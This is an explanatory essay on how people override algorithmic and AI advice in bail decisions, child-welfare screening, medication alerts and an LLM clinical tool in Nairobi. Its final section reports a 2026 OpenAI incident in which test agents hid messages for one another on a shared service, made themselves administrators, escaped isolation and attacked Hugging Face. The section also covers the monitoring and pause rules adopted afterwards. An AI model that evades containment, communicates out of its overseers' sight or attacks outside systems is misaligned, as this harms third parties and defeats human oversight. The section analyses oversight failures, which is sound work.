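A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The Review of Economic Studies published the latest version in 2025, with the same main results.

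The judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. A simple points system calculated them from facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It recommended detaining the 16 per cent of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest. The judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations. Of the defendants the system would have detained, 54 per cent went free, and of those it would have released, 12 per cent stayed in jail.

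These overrides are hard to check because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so nobody can see whether the judge was right to detain them. Researchers also cannot simply compare how many released defendants miss court or commit crimes, because a lenient judge may release riskier people.

Angelova and her colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would match its result, even if the judge preferred to release more or fewer of them.

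The researchers then had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court's shift system assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so the judges faced similar defendants. Among defendants with scores below a given cut-off, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. This gave them an estimate of the share who would have done so if everyone below the cut-off had been released. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs.

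An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Among the defendants they released, 15.9 per cent missed court or had a new arrest. If everybody had been released, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 per cent, which implies that the people the judges jailed were less risky, on average, than the people they let go. Releasing everybody would still have led to more incidents in total, because more people would have been free.

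The results depend on extending those lines correctly. The 69 per cent figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, but the finding about the algorithm is firmer. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

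*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made the decisions less accurate. These findings may not hold for other courts.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show reliably which ones these were, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm and everyone else, and compared the two groups. The stronger group therefore probably includes some judges who did not beat the algorithm.

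The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the information the algorithm used. The predicted decisions were about equally good for both groups, and slightly worse than the algorithm's. The stronger judges' real decisions were better than the predicted ones, and the weaker judges' were worse. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from how they used information the algorithm did not have.

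The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to race.

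The weaker judges also reacted to vivid events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, even though that case had almost no bearing on the next defendant. The stronger judges' rate did not change significantly. Across all the judges, the stricter decisions did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate.

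The evidence on what made some judges better is less certain than the main result. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls it suggestive because the sample of judges is small. The better judges also attached conditions such as drug treatment or supervision more often, which could have reduced misconduct even if those judges were no better at predicting it.

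Public pressure did not improve the overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Is misconduct all that a judge should consider?

A judge might release a slightly riskier defendant so that he can keep his job or look after his children. That may be a good decision, but the study would count it against the judge. A judge might also care more about preventing violence than preventing missed court dates. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because they also depend on where the police look.

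Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city gives bail judges a narrow task, which is to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. Judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence of those risks. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse in every group. The more accurate judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the weaker judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness.

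This is a good answer to whether the judges did the job the law gave them, but a less complete explanation of why they fell short. Sorting defendants by recorded characteristics cannot show whether a judge was merciful for reasons that nobody recorded. The researchers accept that such motives would change the explanation, though not the finding that the judges did worse by the legal standard. They also say their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once.

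### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The bail study compared judges with an algorithm that was working normally. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how child-welfare screeners respond when the score is wrong.

Call screeners in Allegheny County decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a tool that estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The first version also predicted further calls about the child, and showed the higher of the two risks as a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

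Because of the fault, the tool read some facts about families as zero, so some scores were too low and others too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017, leaving out calls that the law required the county to investigate. Most of the scoring errors were small.

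| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

The screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. When the correct score would have produced a flag, they investigated about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They treated correct scores and scores that were too high much the same, except at the top of the scale.

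Screeners still investigated most of the cases the tool flagged by mistake, compared with about 45 per cent of all cases. In a later analysis, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found a slight automation bias in flagged cases, though screeners overrode the tool appropriately in most of them. Some of the mistaken flags may have done little harm, since a family whose correct score was 17 might have needed a visit anyway.

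The investigations suggest that the screeners had recognised real risk. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those where the score was too low, but in only 15 per cent of the others.

The screeners did use the score. After the county introduced the tool, they investigated 71 per cent of cases whose correct score called for a flag, up from 58 per cent before. Without this rise, the fact that they treated wrong and right scores in much the same way might only have meant that they ignored the score.

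The screeners could catch errors because they heard what the caller said, which the score did not include, and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

### New evidence and evidence counted twice

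An override helps when the person has relevant information that the system lacks. It does harm when the person gives extra weight to something the system has already counted, or reacts to something irrelevant.

Suppose a court has to release 100 of 200 defendants. The algorithm gives the 100 people in group A a 15 per cent risk of misconduct and the 100 in group B a 20 per cent risk, and both figures are right on average. Everyone in group A has missed a court date before, and the algorithm already accounts for this.

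The first judge notices the missed dates and doubles her estimate of group A's odds of misconduct. That raises the probability from 15 to 26 per cent, so she releases group B instead. The second judge learns that half of group B have begun drug treatment, which is not in the algorithm's data. Of those in treatment, 10 per cent would misbehave if released, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. He releases the 50 people in treatment and 50 people from group A.

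| Decision-maker | People released | Expected misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 100 from group A | 15 people |
| First judge | 100 from group B | 20 people |
| Second judge | 50 from group B in treatment, 50 from group A | 12.5 people |

Both judges overrode the algorithm for reasons relevant to risk. The first judge's reason was already in the score, so it should not have changed her estimate. A shocking crime by somebody else should not change it either. That crime is equally likely to have happened whether or not this defendant will misbehave, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

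A score may also help people notice what it leaves out. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 child-protection reports, in which teams of social workers could consult a risk score for some families but not for others. The score summarised each family's history, and when teams had it, they paid more attention to the new allegation and to who had custody of the children. They did not investigate more families overall, but hospital visits for injuries were 29 per cent lower among children in the group with scores. Teams with the score did at least as well as the researchers' best-case estimate for the algorithm alone, although that comparison is imprecise.

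People can also make better decisions by following the score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

### Recent experiments on rejecting AI advice

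Experiments since 2025 have tested whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. Having information that the AI lacks makes a large difference. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided which job candidates to hire, with advice from an AI that had ratings for education and experience. Halfway through, they also received a personality rating and learned that the AI did not have it. Their accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points if they saw only the AI's recommendation, but by 15.0 points if they also read a long account of its reasoning. The reasoning made them agree with the AI more often, even though they knew it lacked the personality rating.

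Showing how an AI system reached its answer can also create false confidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see whether the two sources led to the same assessment. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the sources agreed. People followed the advice more when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement did not change their decisions.

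Without extra information, people often keep their first answer after seeing an AI recommendation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, then saw an AI recommendation. They kept their first answer 78.6 per cent of the time, sometimes because the AI agreed with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.2 per cent, which was still below the AI's 76.2 per cent.

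*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected its advice 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong and 66 per cent of the time if it was right. A rejection was therefore only weak evidence that the AI was wrong, with a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.66, or about 1.2. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, people made about 13 mistaken rejections for every 10 correct ones.

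The researchers used the same data to test a different procedure, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of cases when it was right, but sided against it in only 47 per cent when it was wrong. The procedure was still more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten data sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, because the AI was usually right. It required a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

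## Alerts that check doctors: from medication warnings to an AI reviewer

Unlike the hotline screeners, who saw a risk score before they decided, doctors often get an automated warning after they have decided. When a doctor enters a prescription on a hospital computer, software checks it against the patient's record and a set of rules. It may warn that the drug interacts with another one, that the patient has a recorded allergy, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

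Doctors override most of these alerts. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) reports that prescribers overrode 69 per cent of the 199 alerts observed on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports a 92 per cent override rate for 7,098 drug-interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital.

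True override rates may be even higher. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who cancelled an order after an alert entered it again later, so it counted an override whenever the same patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours.

### What reviewers found in the records

Researchers check whether overrides were sound by asking experts to read the patient records for a sample of them. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) reports that doctors overrode 53 per cent of about 157,000 alerts, and that reviewers judged 53 per cent of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate.

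That average combined very different results for different types of alert. Reviewers approved 92 per cent of the overrides of allergy alerts but only 12 per cent of the overrides of kidney-function alerts. Doctors had overridden the two types almost equally often, 77 and 78 per cent of the time, so the override rates alone would not have shown this difference.

A separate analysis of kidney alerts, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, had slightly more favourable results for the doctors. It found 29 per cent of 289 overrides appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily. Forty of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5 per cent of those, compared with an average of 70 per cent for the other prescribers.

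Drug-interaction alerts fall in between. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) found that doctors in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals overrode 60 per cent of them. Reviewers judged 68 per cent of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The sample came from the 62 doctors who overrode most often, so it may not represent their colleagues.

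### Bad alerts, bad overrides or both

Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, of which 60 are useless and 40 point to a real problem. Three doctors respond in different ways.

| Doctor | Alerts overridden | Overrides that were right | Real problems dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each alert and judges it correctly | 60 | 60 (100%) | 0 |
| Dismisses 60 alerts at random | 60 | 36 (60%) | 24 |
| Dismisses every alert | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 |

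The first two doctors have the same override rate, although only one of them uses any judgement. The third gets 60 per cent of overrides right without reading the alerts. Reviewers therefore can't tell from overrides alone whether doctors are distinguishing good alerts from bad ones. They also have to look at the alerts that doctors accepted, as in the study that tracked repeated orders.

Even so, a hospital can review overrides to see where to start. If doctors are nearly always right to override one type of alert, as with allergy alerts, the hospital should rewrite or remove the alert. If they are nearly always wrong, as with kidney function alerts, the alert is sound and the hospital needs to find out why doctors dismiss it. Useless alerts probably contribute to these wrong overrides by causing alarm fatigue.

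### Harm in intensive care

An inappropriate override does not always cause harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), includes a study by Wong and colleagues of what followed 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care. Reviewers judged 82 per cent of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

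On those figures, fewer than a fifth of the overrides accounted for more than half of the injuries. The comparison is observational, and inappropriate overrides may have been more common among patients already in more danger. If the reviewers knew how patients had fared, outcome bias may also have made them harsher on overrides that ended badly. But a sixfold difference is large. Justified overrides still carried some risk, at 2.7 injuries per 100, because a patient may need a dangerous drug when the alternative is worse.

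### Asking for a reason and blocking the order

Many systems make the doctor choose a reason before overriding. In the Saudi hospital the most common choice was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33 per cent. Slight and colleagues checked whether doctors who chose this reason then monitored the patient. Of 121 appropriate overrides with that reason, the records showed monitoring in only 43. Some doctors also wrote that the patient had taken the two drugs together before, but nothing in the record confirmed it.

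A menu of override reasons records what doctors claimed and may make some of them reconsider, but it is weak evidence of what they did next. When a doctor selects a reason that promises a follow-up, such as a blood test, it would be more useful for the software to order it.

Blocking an order changes behaviour much more. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. The near-total block applied to prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who take both. Clinicians who met the block dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the comparison group.

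The trial ended early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. The rule treated their prescriptions as mistakes, and the software could not detect that the patients needed the drugs.

### An AI reviewer in Nairobi

Prescribing alerts apply fixed rules to a few fields in the patient's record, while a language model can read the whole record, including the doctor's notes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to do this. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship.

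The tool runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the history, the tests or the diagnosis. A green tick means it has found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up signals a possible danger, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything. In one case, a toddler's blood test showed anaemia but the diagnosis listed only tonsillitis. The tool showed a red pop-up, and the clinician added anaemia to the diagnosis.

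*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the tool in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. For the others, the software logged the flags it would have raised without showing them. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

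The error rates below are approximate, worked out from the published reductions for the main period of the study.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians judged that half of the visits still contained a treatment error, but they often disagreed with each other, and they rated what clinicians had written down. OpenAI paid for the study, whose authors included staff from OpenAI and Penda.

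The treatment flags were informative. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 per cent of visits that ended with a red treatment flag, 54 per cent with a yellow one and 34 per cent with a green one. For tests, the rates were 29, 33 and 31 per cent, so the colour was no guide to whether the choice of tests was wrong.

### What coaching changed

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last flag in at least one category was red. At first, this rate was 35 to 40 per cent both for clinicians who could see the red flags and for those who could not.

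From March, Penda's managers and respected colleagues used real cases to explain the tool and coached clinicians individually. They also told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month and 13 per cent afterwards.

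Coaching may not fully explain the improvement. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that clinicians had ignored red flags because they did not know how important these were. But in the first month the software was slow, and red flags did not always appear. Engineers fixed these problems at about the same time as coaching began. One infant with fever and low oxygen died during that month after the tool raised several red flags recommending oxygen. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements.

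Rewarding clinicians for clearing red flags also has a risk, because they can lower their red-flag rate by obeying a mistaken flag or by rewording the notes until the colour changes. One clinician complained of getting a red flag for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything taken by mouth. That clinician was right to override the flag, but the ranking would have counted the override as a failure. The physicians' ratings give some reassurance, since they showed that errors fell along with the red flags.

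Clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits that began with a red flag fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while the other group's rate hardly changed.

### The trial of 2026

The first study found fewer errors on paper but no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of outcomes at Penda's 16 clinics, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

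After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The range of uncertainty ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial could not show that the tool reduced failures. It was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement. Experts still rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

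The tool helped some patients. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that its check had led her to refer an infant, and that a specialist confirmed the infant had a heart defect. She said the child "would have just gone home" otherwise.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red flags from the trial. They rated 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They then judged whether the clinician's response was justified.

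| Clinician's response to the red flag | Number | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

These were mostly bad overrides of good alerts, unlike the overrides of allergy warnings. The trial offered clinicians no incentives to follow the tool, which may be why they fully followed so few flags. The experts had read the AI's advice before judging the clinicians, so automation bias could have affected their judgments too. They also could not know what clinicians had seen in patients but not written down.

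GPT-4o is now well behind the best models. A newer model would probably miss fewer errors, but it could improve the red flags only a little, because 92 per cent of them were already sound. More of the remaining benefit from red flags depends on how clinicians respond to them.

### When clinicians accept bad advice

Clinicians can also fail by following the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda's clinicians had an earlier version that gave advice only when consulted. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of visits. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits it led clinicians to remove a risk completely. The benefits outnumbered the harms, but clinicians were poor at filtering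 out harmful advice.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured this filtering directly in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined each patient and compared the original and revised plans, without knowing which was which for most of the study.

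The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. But recommendations about tests and drugs were as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. The physicians saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results.

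Yet the health workers were very satisfied with the advice, and academic doctors who read only the notes rated the revised plans higher. The Kano physicians could also be wrong, but they had seen the patients. A language model can make notes more complete and consistent without improving care, so this result casts doubt on all the studies that rely on records, including the reviews of overridden prescribing alerts and the error rates at Penda.

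### How much authority should the checker have?

A checking system can have four levels of authority.

| Level | What the clinician must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Nothing | Clinicians used Penda's first, on-request version in only about 60% of visits |
| Interrupt | Acknowledge the alert | Doctors override most prescribing alerts; the share of Penda visits left in red halved after coaching and software fixes |
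| Demand a reason | Choose or write one | Doctors often did not do what they had said they would |
| Block | Change the order or get someone to release it | Changed far more orders, but delayed necessary treatment |

Higher-level alerts need to be more accurate because their false alarms do more harm. A needless yellow bell does no harm if the clinician ignores it. A needless pop-up takes a little time and attention, which adds up. In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, though the later trial found 11 minutes in both groups. A needless block can prevent a patient from getting the right drug.

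The outpatient figures show how much this depends on the type of alert. Doctors overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts, and reviewers approved 92 per cent of those overrides. If the software had blocked every order that triggered an allergy alert, at least 71 per cent of the blocks would have stopped a prescription the reviewers considered reasonable. For kidney alerts, the same calculation gives about 9 per cent. A hospital could sensibly make kidney alerts harder to override than allergy alerts, even though both come from the same system.

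Doctors, unlike pilots on a collision course, usually have time to check, so most alerts only need to interrupt them. Blocking an order makes sense only if it is almost never right, such as a tenfold overdose, and somebody on duty can release it within minutes.

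## OpenAI, June 2026: an alert about AI agents and a test that went on

On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on the company's research network. Responders traced it to an internal test of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took login credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

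The advice to continue was an override, because the staff had confirmed that the alert was about something real but decided it was no reason to act.

Most of the evidence comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, so their review did not cover the June decision.

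### From the first sighting to the break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Many of these environments shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Since May, agents had been using this service to leave messages for one another.

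| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package service |
| 27 June | The security tool raises its alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents knocks out the package service |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that someone has gained administrator access, take the service offline and rebuild it |
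| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the tests and links its agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

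### Whose activity it was, and whether it was allowed

The June alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections on a network to see which ones are open. Intruders do this, so the responders needed to find out who was behind it. Tracing it to the test was useful because an outside attacker would have required a very different response. It also gave them a plausible benign explanation, since a test that asks agents to attack software will produce activity that looks hostile, and many alerts about it will be harmless.

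But agents can also go beyond what a test allows, and knowing that the activity came from them did not show whether they had. It made this more likely, because it ruled out an outside intruder. Suppose that half of such alerts come from intruders, 45 per cent from agents doing what a test allows and 5 per cent from agents going beyond it. Once the staff have ruled out an intruder, the probability that the agents are going beyond the test doubles to 10 per cent.

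A second check would have compared the activity with what the test permitted. The responders already had much of the evidence, because they had found agents using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. It was meant for neither. OpenAI let some agents delegate work to each other through an approved tool, so a responder might have mistaken the messages for a normal feature. The people running the test could have said whether the messages were part of one.

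The responders could also have checked who had administrator access to the package service. Agents had created administrator accounts for themselves the day before the alert. The responders could have read the agents' chain of thought too, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 26 June one agent wrote that it was surprised to find it had administrator access and that it planned to create a new account. Either record would have shown that the agents were far outside the test.

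Even if it was reasonable for the staff to let the test run while they investigated, they could have decided what would make them stop it. The agents stayed active on the package service for another week, so the staff would have found the new accounts if they had checked again on any of those days.

### What a pause would have cost

Stopping a test wastes computing time and delays the results, but staff can restart it. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests stopped for about two days in early July while engineers rebuilt the package service, which gives some idea of how much a short pause disrupts the work. The later response was far more disruptive, as OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

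Suppose a pause in June would have cost $200,000, serious misconduct by the agents would have cost $20 million, and a pause would have had a one in four chance of preventing it. If the agents were out of bounds, the expected benefit of pausing is $5 million, so pausing makes sense if the probability that they were out of bounds is above about 4 per cent. The 10 per cent in the earlier example is well above that, even before counting the message board as evidence.

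A pause in June might have failed. OpenAI stopped the tests in July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A June pause would have helped only if staff had used it to find out what the agents were doing and why.

The UK government's AI Security Institute handled a similar alert differently. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. The comparison is a little unfair to the June responders, because by then people in the field already knew about the Hugging Face incident.

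### What each team knew

By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen the agents' message board, their unauthorised internet access, the port sweep and the takeover of the package service, but different people had seen different parts. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

They treated the incident mainly as a fault in the package service. They blocked the route the agents had used, removed the shared credentials and told the service's developer about the flaw. These repairs were sensible but did not address why the agents kept looking for ways out. The model that did most of the later damage had been trained while the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, so closing one route was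 unlikely to stop them looking for another.

On 6 July, before the tests resumed and less than 12 hours after the rebuilt service came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. The repairs had stopped these attempts, but the attempts were another reason to be cautious about restarting.

Each group could explain what it saw, as successive shifts on the Michigan pipeline had. A researcher might see an agent's unapproved shortcut as an ordinary training problem, and a security analyst might see a port sweep as a normal by-product of a hacking test. OpenAI says such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. It now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The last point seems important because OpenAI's report says the on-call staff "advised"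 that stopping was not required, which leaves it unclear who was responsible for the decision.

### "Could" or "should"

OpenAI's technical report says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's blog post of the same day says they "should have", which accepts that OpenAI made a mistake and not only that an earlier response was possible. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either. An earlier response might not have prevented the break-in, as the July restart shows.

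The staff can fairly be excused for not foreseeing an attack on another company. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, so the responders had no precedent. But saying that the problem is clear only in hindsight is a weak excuse for deciding that the test could continue. The staff needed only that day's findings and a description of the test to see that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had approved.

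Some outside experts were much harsher. Jake Williams, a security specialist, called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence" in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). He argues that the security team knew agents were attacking the package service but did not make sure it would detect the next attempt. This criticism applies more to the July restart than to the June alert, because by July the responders had evidence of a serious compromise. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the chains of thought of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in.

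OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved that monitoring by studying this incident, so the result may overstate how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar incident.

### The thirty-minute rule

On 18 August OpenAI announced a new rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Simple detectors continuously monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes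 that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, an activity stops unless somebody shows that the alert is false. If "conclusively" means 99 per cent sure, staff should pause whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the danger is real. They no longer have to explain what the agents are doing before stopping them.

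The company also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so a pause could come up to an hour after detection. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to go from their first foothold at Hugging Face to control of several groups of servers. A pause after an hour would have prevented most of that, but might come too late to stop a faster attack.

It is less certain that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. That alert came from a network security tool, not from the new monitoring system, and might not have counted as top priority. The outcome would also have depended on what staff meant by a false positive: they could have dismissed the alert within the half-hour if they meant that there was no outside intruder, but would have had to pause the test if they meant that no agent had crossed a security boundary. OpenAI's definition of a top-priority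 alert supports the second meaning, but responders need to know this before an alert arrives.

### How many alerts people can review

The rule is burdensome if most alerts are false and staff cannot quickly prove it. OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its own coding agents gives an idea of how common alerts are. In March 2026 the company reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of monitored sessions. According to AINews, an AI model read and graded the full record of each session within 30 minutes of its end, and the system sent possible problems to human teams. The monitor could therefore catch misconduct soon after a session, but it was not designed to stop one in progress.

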